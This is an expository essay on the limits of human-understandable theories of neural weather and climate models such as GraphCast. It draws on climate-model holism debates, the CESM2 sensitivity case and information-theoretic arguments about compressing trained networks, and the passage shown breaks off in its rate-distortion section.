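# The limits of human-understandable theories of deep learning models of complex systems, with climate modelling as the main case

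## What is a theory of a learned climate model supposed to explain?

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, usually together with the ocean, the ice and the land. For decades scientists wrote these programs from the equations of physics. More recently engineers have built weather and climate models by deep learning. They adjust the numbers in a neural network, which is a very long formula, until it reproduces past weather. On some short-range measures the networks now forecast better than the physics-based programs. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) call how the networks arrive at their forecasts "largely unknown". A theory of such a network would describe what it computes in far less space than the network takes up. Whether such a theory exists, and whether a person could follow it, depends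 on exactly what it is meant to explain.

### Physics on a grid

A physics-based climate model divides the Earth into a three-dimensional grid. At each grid point it computes temperature, wind, pressure and humidity from equations for fluid motion, radiation and energy, then repeats the calculation for the next time step. Many clouds and most turbulence are smaller than a grid cell, so modellers add rules, called parameterisations, that estimate their combined effect from the surrounding large-scale conditions. *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (Zheng, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that these rules are partly empirical. Modellers tune the numbers in them until the simulated climate agrees with observations, so a physics-based model also contains fitted numbers. Its code is also too long for one person to follow, which is part of the gap between simulation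 and understanding that the climate scientist Isaac Held described in 2005.

Programs of this kind also help produce the data from which AI weather models learn. Satellites, weather stations and aircraft leave much of the atmosphere unmeasured at any given moment, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) combines their observations with a short forecast to estimate the current state of the whole atmosphere. This estimate is called an "analysis", and ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) outlines the procedure. A reanalysis applies the same method to past decades. A network that trains on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, learns from a record that a physics-based model helped to fill in.

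### Inside GraphCast

GraphCast is a neural network from Google DeepMind that forecasts the weather (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *GraphCast*). It covers the globe with 1,038,240 grid points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator, and uses 227 numbers to describe the weather at each. Five describe the surface, including rainfall and the temperature two metres up. The other 222 are the values of six quantities, such as wind, temperature and humidity, at 37 pressure levels. One state of the weather is therefore a list of 235,680,480 numbers. GraphCast takes the current state and the one from six hours earlier, and computes the state six hours ahead. To forecast further, the program feeds the output back in as input. A ten-day forecast requires forty steps and takes less than a minute on a single chip.

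An encoder first transfers the grid values onto a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the sphere. In each of the 16 processing layers that follow, every node updates its list of numbers using the lists of the nodes it connects to. Some connections are short and others span a large part of the globe, so information can travel a long way in a few layers. A decoder then transfers the result back to the grid as a change to add to the most recent state.

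A neural network has two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. Training sets the parameters, which then stay fixed. GraphCast has 36.7 million of them and uses the same ones for every forecast. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, so they differ between a day with a hurricane and a calm day. The lists of numbers at the mesh nodes are activations. With 40,962 nodes and 16 layers, a single six-hour step produces about 655,000 such lists.

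Training starts from random parameters. The network makes forecasts for past dates, and a single number, the loss $L$, measures how far they fall from ERA5. For GraphCast the loss is an average squared error in which some pressure levels count more than others. Gradient descent then shifts all the parameters at once in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

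Here $\theta$ is the full list of parameters, $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Lam and colleagues ran this for about four weeks on 32 chips, using 39 years of ERA5 (1979 to 2017), and no one entered any rules about storms or jet streams. They first scored GraphCast on single six-hour steps, then gradually increased to twelve steps in a row. At one state every six hours, 39 years contain about 57,000 states, or 13 trillion numbers, so GraphCast has one parameter for roughly every 370,000 numbers in its training data.

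On data from years after its training period, GraphCast beat ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast on 90.3 per cent of 1,380 targets. It is no longer the leading model. *WeatherNext 3*, a newer Google DeepMind model, produces hourly forecasts, with surface variables on a 0.1-degree grid, and uses the latest satellite data. It now supplies forecasts to Search and Maps, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). GraphCast is still the better example because researchers have studied its internal workings.

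### Hybrids, and the step from weather to climate

A hybrid keeps the physics-based program and swaps one parameterisation for a network. Levine, Mooers and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model*, replaced the rule for deep convection, the tall storm clouds that carry heat and moisture upward in the tropics. Their network has five hidden layers (the layers between input and output). It takes 100 numbers that describe one column of air and returns 245. They trained it on 40 simulated days from a global model with grid cells mostly 2 to 4 kilometres wide, fine enough to simulate deep convection without such a rule. The hybrid ran stably for 15 simulated years. Over many tropical land areas, it moved the daily rainfall peak from midday, where the old rule had put it, to late afternoon, which matches observations.

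This network is easier to build a theory of than GraphCast because it has one job and every input and output has a physical name. Levine and colleagues also arranged the outputs so that the scheme conserves energy and water in each column by construction. But a network that does well on its own can still disrupt the climate model around it, because its errors change the inputs it receives at the next step. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran a learned scheme for cloud droplets, ice and rain inside the ICON model for a simulated decade, and found that good scores in isolation had not been enough. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) describes a convection network that estimates its own error, so the climate model can rely more on a conventional scheme when confidence is low. That version stayed stable for at least 20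 simulated years. The field is still small, and in *AI and climate modeling update*, a review on the site RealClimate, the climate modeller Gavin (2026) judges hybrids to be mostly experimental still.

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a particular time. Climate is the statistics of many such states, including averages, ranges, extremes and trends. A simulation can get every day's weather wrong and still get the climate right, but it has to run for much longer than a weather forecast. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models the observed sea surface temperatures and had them simulate the atmosphere from late 1978 to the end of 2024, which takes more than 67,000 steps for a model with a six-hour step. The models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional model did, though some warmed too slowly. Their results differed when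 the experimenters raised the sea surface temperatures above the observed values. Gavin concludes that no such emulator is a real climate model yet, because none responds properly to carbon dioxide; by that standard, the pure networks are weather models that can run for a very long time.

### The training, the network or the climate

Someone who asks for a theory of a model like GraphCast may want a general account of how training works. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging, and they call it learning mechanics. It starts from four things that engineers know exactly: the architecture (the form of the network), the data, the task that the loss measures, and the learning rule. Researchers can also record every parameter and activation during training, so Simon, Kunin and colleagues think the obstacle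 is the complexity of the process, not a lack of access to it. Learning mechanics aims to explain coarse, aggregate facts, such as how the loss falls as networks grow, so it could succeed completely without explaining how GraphCast tracks a hurricane.

The question of how GraphCast follows a hurricane concerns one trained network and its current parameters. Mechanistic interpretability tries to answer such questions by explaining a network's behaviour through the features and computations inside it. Simon and colleagues compare this field to biology, and learning mechanics to physics.

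A climate scientist may care about neither and instead want to know why tropical rain peaks in the late afternoon. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish this kind of understanding from interpreting an algorithm. They point out that scientists would still ask why even if an oracle gave them perfect predictions.

A true account of the network can be useless as an account of the climate. Henn and colleagues excluded carbon dioxide from the inputs to their eight models because it rose steadily through the training years. A network can use the carbon dioxide level to tell the date, and so learn when particular events happened, such as major El Niños (warm spells in the tropical Pacific). A theory that described this shortcut would be correct and would identify something important about the network, but it would not help explain the climate.

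Similarly, a theory of GraphCast has to reproduce the blur in its forecasts, which a theory of the atmosphere should not. The forecasts become smoother the further ahead they reach, and Lam and colleagues attribute this to training over several steps. When a storm's position is uncertain, a smeared-out storm has a lower squared error than a sharp one in the wrong place.

How far people can understand learned climate models therefore depends on how far they can understand both the trained network and the climate. The general theory of training matters here only where it helps explain one of these, as it does with the blur.

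### Size, error and scope

Call a description of a system a compact theory if it is much smaller than the system and reproduces the system's behaviour within a stated error over a stated range of cases. For a network $f$ and a candidate theory $g$, that means

$$|g| \ll |f| \quad \text{and} \quad d\big(g(x), f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } x \in S$$

where $|\cdot|$ is the length of a description, $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are, $\varepsilon$ is the error one will tolerate and $S$ is the scope. For a theory of the climate, observations take the place of $f(x)$, and the natural yardstick for size is the large model that would otherwise do the job.

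A theory can easily have any two of small size, small error and wide scope. GraphCast's own parameters describe GraphCast without error for every input, but they would fill about 73,000 pages at 500 to a page. "Tomorrow will be like today" is one sentence long and covers every day. Gavin remarks that this forecast, called persistence, is pretty good most of the time, but its errors are largest when the weather changes. A theory can also be both small and accurate if its scope is narrow enough. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes LIME, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of one input and fits a simple linear formula to the network's outputs. The formula may be excellent near that input but useless for next week's weather.

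This is why a claim of understanding that leaves out size, error or scope cannot be checked. Suppose somebody claims that GraphCast "works by tracking pressure patterns". If they state no error, no forecast counts against the claim. If they state no scope, they can dismiss a failure in the tropics as outside it. If they set no limit on size, they can keep adding exceptions until the theory is as long as the network. The standard still leaves room for judgement, since a longer theory can usually achieve a smaller error (the best available trade-offs form a Pareto front), and the definition doesn't set how small either must be.

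*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, June 2026) likens a model's interpretability to its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. In this view, a neural network and Newton's law of gravity differ only in size. Newton's law is one line with one constant, and its form shows that it shouldn't be trusted at distances close to zero. The analogy gives "simple" a definite meaning, but description length doesn't measure a model's error or scope, and a short description may still be no use to a human reader. Gambhir and colleagues give an example when they compare deep networks to a pseudo-random number generator, which can be a few lines of code even though nobody can predict its output by reading them.

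### Grades of understanding

Scientists routinely use models for which they have no compact theory, and they understand some better than others. O'Loughlin and colleagues distinguish three grades of understanding.

Instrumental understanding is knowing how well a model performs, for instance its error rate on a test. The 90.3 per cent figure for GraphCast is an example. It covers 69 of the 227 variables and forecasts of up to ten days, and it excludes rainfall because ERA5's rainfall has known biases. It does not describe how the network gets its results.

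Statistical understanding of a model means having a reason to trust it based on how its outputs depend on its inputs. One group made saliency maps for networks that add local detail to coarse climate data. These maps mark the inputs that most affect an output. In one network, predictions of near-surface temperature over North America depended most on air temperature at several heights. This gives some reason to trust the network, but O'Loughlin and colleagues warn that a saliency map can look physically sensible and have little to do with how the network reached its answer. Different mapping methods also sometimes give incompatible explanations of the same prediction.

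Component-level understanding means being able to trace a success or failure to a particular part of the model. For example, an early AI weather model became unstable in forecasts of ten days or more. Its developers suspected the network's Fourier transform, which breaks a field into waves and treats the map as flat, with edges that wrap around. This assumption fails at the poles. A later version used waves suited to a sphere and stayed stable for up to a year.

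In that case, people had designed the part that caused the problem. Parts that form during training are harder to find because nobody labelled them. O'Loughlin and colleagues give an example from image generation, where researchers in 2018 identified groups of neurons that control the trees in a picture. Turning on more of these neurons produced more or bigger trees without changing the rest of the scene. MacMillan and Ouellette look for comparable parts in GraphCast with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations at each node as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

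## Do scientists understand the climate models they wrote themselves?

### A theory of the climate in one line

The simplest useful theory of the climate treats the Earth as a single point with one temperature. The planet intercepts sunlight over a disc of area $\pi R^2$, but its surface has an area of $4\pi R^2$, so each square metre receives on average a quarter of the sunlight's full strength $S$. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect a fraction $\alpha$ of this, called the albedo. The surface also radiates heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature $T$. When the temperature is steady, the planet loses as much energy as it absorbs:

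$$\frac{S(1-\alpha)}{4} = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

Here $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and $\varepsilon$ is the effective emissivity, roughly the share of the surface's heat that escapes to space. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the tolerated error, which used the same letter earlier.) With $S = 1361$ watts per square metre and $\alpha = 0.3$, the planet absorbs 238 watts per square metre. If all the surface's heat escaped, $\varepsilon$ would be 1 and the temperature would be about 255 K, or −18°C. The real average is about 288 K, or 15°C, because greenhouse gases and clouds hold some of the heat back. An emissivity of about 0.61 reproduces this temperature.

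The equation predicts how the temperature responds to a change, but it doesn't really predict 288 K, because the 0.61 is a fitted number. If the sun brightened by 1 per cent and nothing else changed, the Earth would warm by about 0.7°C. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air holds back roughly 4 more watts per square metre, which by the same arithmetic gives about 1.2°C of warming.

The equation is a very good compact theory of a single temperature, but it assumes that nothing else changes. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which lowers the emissivity. Melting ice lowers the albedo, and clouds affect both. The equation also gives no information about rainfall, regions or extremes, because it contains only that one temperature.

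For almost everything else, climate scientists use programs with "millions of lines of code", as Jeevanjee, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2017) describe them in *A perspective on climate model hierarchies*. Balaji, Couvreux and colleagues (2022), in *Are General Circulation Models Obsolete?*, write the structure of such a program as

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial t} = R(x) + U(x) + P(x) + F$$

where $x$ is the state of the atmosphere and ocean at every grid point. $R$ is the fluid motion that the grid can resolve, $U$ is the motion too small for it, $P$ covers other processes such as radiation and the formation of rain, and $F$ stands for outside influences such as the sun and human emissions. Parameterisations supply $U$ and much of $P$. A typical grid may have 20 million points, and simulating a century takes about 3 million time steps. Nobody can follow all these calculations as the model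 runs, as O'Loughlin and colleagues acknowledge. Philosophers call this condition epistemic opacity: the user cannot know all the steps that matter for trusting the result. It was a feature of climate science well before neural networks arrived.

### Held's hierarchy of models

Held argued in *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005) that climate scientists' efforts to simulate the climate had become disconnected from their efforts to understand it. They simulate it with comprehensive models that include as much as possible, and try to understand it with idealised models that reduce a phenomenon to its essentials. The comprehensive models kept improving, but few people could say how their behaviour related to that of the idealised models.

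Held thinks people come to understand a complex system by comparing it with simpler ones. Climate science therefore needs a hierarchy of models rather than a single simple one, so that researchers can add or remove one source of complexity at a time and see how the behaviour changes.

Held's example of a field where this has worked is biology. Molecular biologists can study a bacterium, then a fruit fly, then a mouse, and much of what holds in the simple organisms also holds in humans because they share an evolutionary history. Held suggests that progress would have been much slower if biologists had each studied a favourite insect instead of concentrating on a few species. Climate scientists have no natural equivalent, because the few other planets with atmospheres are each peculiar in their own way. They have to invent simple climates and persuade colleagues to spend years studying them.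 Held's choice for the *E. coli* of climate models was a two-layer model of the mid-latitude jet stream, which dates from 1956 and leaves out water vapour.

Held also argued that understanding has a practical use, because modellers can't test every part of a climate model on its own. They can check the code for radiation through clear skies against much finer calculations that rest on laboratory measurements, so they don't need a theory of the whole model for that part. Deep convection had no such benchmark in 2005. Modellers tried out ideas and kept what helped, which Held called tinkering, without meaning it as an insult. For example, many models produced a spurious second band of rain in the tropical Pacific. A modeller who knew which aspect of the convection scheme made this worse would have a better idea of what to change.

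Twelve years later, Jeevanjee and colleagues could point to successes. Researchers can test an explanation by switching off the mechanism it depends on in a model. For example, the poles warm faster than the rest of the planet even in simulations of an all-ocean planet with no ice. Faster polar warming can therefore occur without melting ice, which is a familiar explanation for why the Arctic warms faster than the rest of the Earth. Melting ice uncovers dark water, which absorbs more sunlight, and this may well add to the effect on the real Earth.

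The method has done less for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Jeevanjee and colleagues report that estimates of it vary as much among simpler models as among comprehensive ones. In one set of highly idealised simulations, changing only the size of the simulated area changed sensitivity by a factor of two. So a simpler model isn't always easier to understand, and clouds remained the hardest part to understand. The field still lacked the simple, widely shared model with interactive clouds that Held had specifically asked for.

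### The argument that the parts cannot be separated

Held saw the gap as unfinished work. *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (Lenhard and Winsberg, 2010) argues that part of it may be impossible to close. Lenhard and Winsberg doubt that scientists can achieve "analytic understanding", the ability to determine how far each part of a model contributes to its successes and failures. The step-by-step account of their reasoning below draws on a detailed restatement by the philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (2023) and, for the step on tuning, on *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (Lenhard, 2016).

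1. The parts of a climate model interact all the time it runs. The convection scheme changes the humidity, the cloud scheme reads the new humidity, and the clouds then alter the heating that drives convection. The output is therefore not a combination of separate results that somebody could check one by one. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy modularity".
2. Modellers develop a new part inside an existing model and patch it until the whole thing works. A patch of this kind, known as a kludge, may suit only the model as it was at the time.
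3. Later code comes to depend on the earlier patches, so they become hard to remove.
4. Modellers tune the numbers in one part by looking at the behaviour of the whole, so an error in one place can end up cancelling an error somewhere else.
5. A good overall result therefore doesn't show that any particular part is right, and a bad one doesn't show which part is wrong.

This conclusion is called confirmation holism. It extends an older point in the philosophy of science, that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone because the result also depends on many other assumptions, including ones about the instruments.

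Tuning can hide errors even in the one-line energy balance. An albedo of 0.25 with an emissivity of 0.65 gives 288 K, just like 0.3 with 0.61. Someone who checks only the global temperature cannot tell that the first pair is wrong. Satellites measure reflected sunlight directly, so this error is easy to catch. A cloud scheme is much harder to check. According to Lenhard, it typically has more than two dozen adjustable numbers, and most have no clear physical meaning, so there may be nothing to measure. A better cloud scheme can even make a model worse at first, because the rest of the model was tuned to compensate for the old scheme's errors.

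Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that analytic understanding of complex climate models is "either extremely difficult or even impossible". They also expect different models to keep giving different forecasts. In a later paper, they call such models "analytically impenetrable".

The steps support "extremely difficult" much better than "impossible", which is a far stronger conclusion. People can work out what one part does even when it interacts with others, as engineers do with engines. Lenhard accepts in the 2016 paper that holism comes in degrees and that programmers can keep it under control by regularly cleaning up their code, though he doubts that they often will.

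Tuning can also expose errors, which is why Balaji and colleagues defend it. If modellers search the whole plausible range of a scheme's numbers and find no combination that fits the observations, the form of the scheme is wrong. This test requires many independent observations. With only one or two, some combination of wrong numbers will usually fit, as happened with the energy balance.

### Tracing errors in practice

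Lenhard and Winsberg also offered evidence from model intercomparisons, projects in which many groups run the same experiment. In the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989, 31 groups ran their models with the same observed sea surface temperatures. The organisers hoped to attribute the models' strengths and weaknesses to particular components. They managed this only to a limited degree, and the aim was less prominent in later projects.

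O'Loughlin thinks this evidence supports a different diagnosis, that attribution would have been hard even if every group had understood its own model perfectly. The 31 models were developed independently and differed in many ways at once, and the knowledge of how each one had been built and tuned mostly stayed with the group that built it. Comparing them went against the "first law of climate modeling" that the climate scientist Stephen Schneider had proposed in 1979, which was to make no more than one change at a time.

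Some attempts at diagnosis still succeeded. In 1995 Peter Gleckler and colleagues calculated how much heat the ocean would have to carry for the energy budgets of 15 atmosphere models to balance. In some models, the heat had to flow in the wrong direction across much of the Southern Hemisphere, north and away from the pole. The group suspected the models' clouds, so they replaced the simulated effect of clouds on radiation with values derived from observations. When they repeated the calculation, the heat flowed the right way. This was a real test, because the direction could have stayed wrong, which would have ruled out clouds as the cause. But the group didn't examine each model individually, so the result doesn't identify what was wrong with any particular cloud scheme.

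A 2014 study by Giovanni Pitari and colleagues came closer to tracing a difference between models to their code. It compared four models' simulations of a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. In one model, the upper polar stratosphere cooled more than in the other three. That model was also the only one that left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of the sulphate particles, and Pitari's group could explain how this omission changed the ozone and thereby the temperature. Because they had only four models and a detailed description of each, they had far fewer possible causes to consider.

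The component that seems most likely to cause a climate model's errors is sometimes not the cause. In 1997 Sengupta and Boyle studied four models that descended from the same code. Three of them shared a convection scheme, yet these three did not make similar errors. Differences in how the models handled land and radiation appeared to matter more.

O'Loughlin adds that Lenhard and Winsberg never make clear what would count as success. Whichever part a modeller blames, a determined sceptic can reply that other parts contributed too, and ask how much each contributed, as a percentage. If that reply is always available, no evidence could count against the sceptic, and looking at the intercomparisons would have been pointless.

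This seems right, since the cases show that modellers can sometimes trace an error to a part of a model, which is enough to refute the claim that this is impossible. But they don't show how often it happens. The 1989 project led to 26 diagnostic subprojects, and O'Loughlin counts "several" as having found some sources of error. Failed diagnoses are less likely to be published, and some of the published diagnoses are tentative.

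### The models that warmed too much

The latest completed generation of comprehensive models is a harder test. Their climate sensitivities range from 1.8 to 5.6°C, a much wider spread than in earlier generations, according to *Constraining the climate sensitivity in CESM2 through simulation of the Last Glacial Maximum*. CESM2, a leading American model, has one of the highest, at 5.3°C, while its two predecessors had values of 3 to 4°C. The increase was awkward because CESM2 had more realistic clouds than its predecessors and reproduced twentieth-century warming well.

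Its developers were used to tracing the causes of errors. O'Loughlin describes how they once ran the model nearly 300 times to find out why new emissions data made the simulated surface too warm. They traced the problem to cloud formation, which depends on airborne particles.

*LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2* (Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues, 2022) investigated CESM2's high sensitivity by simulating the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. Evidence from the period suggests that the world was about 5.6°C colder than before industrialisation (likely range 4.4 to 6.8°C). CESM2's simulation was far too cold. Zhu and colleagues then put older cloud schemes back into the model, one at a time, and tried two changes to the new cloud microphysics scheme, which handles the growth of droplets and ice particles.

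| Version of the model | Ice-age cooling after 100 simulated years |
|---|---|
| All the new cloud schemes | 9.0°C |
| All the older cloud schemes | 6.3°C |
| Only the microphysics older | 6.3°C |
| Only the formation of ice particles older | 5.9°C |
| Only turbulence and shallow clouds older | 8.9°C |
| New schemes, without a cap on ice particles | 6.9°C |
| New schemes, without the cap and with shorter time steps | 6.4°C |

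The cap in the last two rows was a limit on the number of ice particles in a cloud. Programmers had written it to prevent problems with an older scheme and longer time steps. When modellers introduced the new scheme for forming ice particles, they did not update the cap. It is an example of the leftover patches that Lenhard and Winsberg describe. Modellers did find the problem, which Shaw and colleagues reported in 2022 in a study of Arctic clouds. Zhu and colleagues could explain on physical grounds why the cap was no longer appropriate, and they largely corrected the excessive cooling by removing it and shortening the time steps. A version of CESM2 with these changes has a sensitivity of about 4°C.

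The same table partly supports Lenhard and Winsberg. Going back to the older microphysics removed 2.7°C of cooling, and going back to the older formation of ice particles removed 3.1°C. If these contributions were separate, doing both should have removed 5.8°C, but going back to all the older cloud schemes together removed only 2.7°C. The effects are not additive, so there is no single figure for how much of the error is due to the microphysics. Analytic understanding in the strict sense, which would assign each part a share of the error, is therefore not possible here, even with more computer time.

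Removing the cap by itself gave some northern clouds about ten times as many ice particles as observers find in real ones, so the shorter time steps were needed to bring the number down. They also reduced the sensitivity further, for reasons Zhu and colleagues could not fully explain. The repaired model matches some satellite observations of clouds better than before and others worse. In a 500-year run of the ice age it cooled by 6.7°C, just within the likely range, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the cooling would eventually reach about 7.3°C, slightly too much.

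In *Fixing High-ECS Models*, Castillo Brache (2022) also warns that a repair of this kind might work only because something else in the model compensates for it. That could already have happened in CESM2. Particles from pollution cool the climate, and if the model exaggerated this cooling as well as the warming from greenhouse gases, the two errors would roughly cancel over the twentieth century. Swapping one part at a time cannot rule this out, because the rest of the model stays the same. Simulating a very different climate is a better check. The model's excessive sensitivity became obvious in the ice-age simulations, where there was no industrial pollution to hide it.

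O'Loughlin's reply therefore refutes the claim that nobody can trace a climate model's failures to its parts, but it doesn't restore the ideal Lenhard and Winsberg began with. Modellers have a more local understanding. They can show that changing a particular piece of code in a particular model fixes a particular error, and they can often give a physical reason. Doing so took a great many runs and a test in a climate far from the one they had tuned the model for.

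### A fair standard for a neural network

The two sides have since moved closer together than their stated positions suggest. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling* (Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker, 2020), Lenhard accepts that modellers gain a "pragmatic" understanding. By working with a model, they get a feel for which adjustments produce which behaviour, as a mechanic does with an engine. O'Loughlin credits them with tacit working knowledge, which sounds much the same. Lenhard considers this weaker than deriving the behaviour from principles, and he is surely right, but it is enough to find a misplaced cap on ice particles.

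It would therefore be unfair to reject a neural network because no one can follow all its steps or divide the credit for a forecast among its parts, since comprehensive climate models fail both tests too. But good results on past data are not enough, as the twentieth-century record of CESM2 shows. O'Loughlin and colleagues propose component-level understanding as the goal for both kinds of model. The ice-age case suggests that, in practice, researchers should be able to name a part, predict what changing it will do, and confirm the prediction, ideally in conditions that had no role in fitting the model.

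This standard will usually be harder for a network to meet. A cloud scheme has a name and a purpose before anyone tunes it, and modellers can compare it with measurements of real clouds, but researchers first have to discover the parts of a trained network. Tuning is also a much bigger problem, because training adjusts all 36.7 million of GraphCast's parameters together against a single score, so errors can cancel unnoticed. Researchers do have the large advantage of speed. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, so 300 test runs would take less than five hours.

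## Must a large network have a short description?

Quick experiments can test a short theory of GraphCast only if one exists. Information theory measures the length of a description in bits, so we can use it to ask how short a description of the network could be.

### The counting argument

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

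Here $x$ is the string, $U$ is a fixed programming language and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain the record. Switching to another language changes $K$ by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, and that length doesn't depend on the string.

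Almost all strings resemble the coin tosses. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. Shortening one by more than $k$ bits requires a program of fewer than $n-k$ bits, and the number of such programs is at most

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-k-1} = 2^{n-k} - 1$$

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in $2^k$ can be shortened by more than $k$ bits. For example, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

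GraphCast's 36.7 million parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 587 million bits, or about 73 megabytes. That much plain text would fill roughly sixty 500-page books. (The earlier figure of 73,000 pages was for parameters printed as decimal numbers, which take more than twice as much paper.) If the weights were a random string of that length, the chance that any program half as long could output them would be less than one in $2^{293{,}000{,}000}$.

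Training does not draw weights at random, so the argument doesn't settle whether a trained network has a short description. The same argument would apply to the text of a novel, yet an ordinary zip program can roughly halve its size.

Looking for the shortest program may not settle it either. Finding a short program shows that the complexity is low, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is high, and no algorithm can compute $K$ for every string. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that, for any consistent set of axioms, there is a limit that no particular string's complexity can be proved to exceed, even though nearly all long strings exceed it. For the usual axioms of mathematics, this limit is tiny compared with 73 megabytes, so a sceptic cannot use them to prove that GraphCast's weights have no short exact description.

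### What training puts into the weights

There is good evidence that trained weights are highly redundant. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) mentions a study in which researchers could predict as many as 95 per cent of a network's weights from the other 5 per cent. If the same were true of GraphCast, the weights needed to predict the rest would fill three books instead of sixty.

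A theory also need only reproduce the network's behaviour, and many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, the neurons in a 512-neuron layer can go in any order, as long as their connections move with them. There are $512!$ possible orders, so about 3,900 bits of the layer's description record only the order.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) attributes the regularity in the weights to regularity in the world. Natural laws make the world compressible, the training data inherit that regularity, and a network can handle new cases to the extent that it has learned this structure. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) proves that if a short program in a certain simple language performs a task, then some network with a short description also performs it. This fits the first paper's account,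 but the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find that network.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that networks trained on hard tasks can be compressed very much. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording think that Go needs a great many rules and that, however many a player has learned, the rest still matter. They report that networks for recognising photographs did not readily shrink below about 100,000 free parameters, and that nobody could understand the shrunken versions either. Much of the information such a network needs consists of separate facts that no general principle implies, for example that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them.

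Weather is probably more compressible than photographs, because the same few equations govern the motion of air everywhere. The shapes of coastlines and mountain ranges are probably less compressible, like the facts about balloons. GraphCast is a severe compression of its training data, though nobody could recover the data from it. Its success shows that 73 megabytes are enough to forecast the weather about as well as it does, but not whether one megabyte would be enough.

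### Short recipes and logical depth

Another way to describe a trained network is to give the recipe for making it, which is the training code, the data and the random seed (a number from which the computer generates the starting parameters). If the hardware always does the arithmetic in the same order, anyone who follows the recipe will get the same weights. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects.

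When a program generates the training data, the whole recipe may take up only a few kilobytes. But GraphCast's recipe is short only for someone who already has ERA5, because the training data would take up about 27 terabytes at 16 bits per number, far more than the network.

Even a very short training recipe doesn't explain what the network computes. Someone who has the recipe can reproduce every forecast but still can't tell why the network predicted that a storm would turn north. Lillicrap and Kording likewise argue that engineers understand the training code well but hardly understand the trained network. They conclude that neuroscientists should study how brains learn, since the finished brain may be too complicated to describe.

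The recipe may not even make training easy to understand. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, note that researchers with the code, settings and data have a complete representation of the training process, yet can rarely anticipate its results, even roughly. In one experiment they describe, two versions of a network started with weights drawn from bell curves that differed in a single parameter, and only one version learned the task.

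What the recipe leaves out is the work of carrying it out. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this work, called logical depth. One common version is

$$\text{depth}_s(x) = \min\{\,T(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| \le K(x) + s\,\}$$

where $T(p)$ is the running time of the program and $s$ is a small allowance. The depth of a string is thus the least time in which a program of nearly the shortest possible length can print it. A million zeros are shallow, and so are a million coin tosses, because a program that simply contains the tosses prints them at once. A deep object has a short description, but getting from the description to the object takes a long calculation.

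Given the ERA5 data, GraphCast's weights are probably logically deep, meaning that they have a short description but take a long time to compute from it. Following the training recipe, the known way to produce them, would take roughly two and a half years on a single chip, though nobody has shown that there is no faster way.

A theory that people can use has to be shallow as well as short, so that they can work out its consequences in a few steps. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which bases its account of explanation on description length, concedes that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model humans poorly.

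### The price of accuracy

A theory can be much shorter if it doesn't have to be exact. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the smallest number of bits that will describe something within a given error. Suppose the temperature at some place varies around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8°C. If a typical error of $\delta$ degrees is acceptable, a long record of such temperatures, each independent of the others, needs

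$$R(\delta) = \log_2\frac{8}{\delta} \ \text{ bits per temperature}$$

An error of 8°C requires no bits, since one can report the average every time. An error of 1°C requires 3 bits, and each further halving of the error requires one more.

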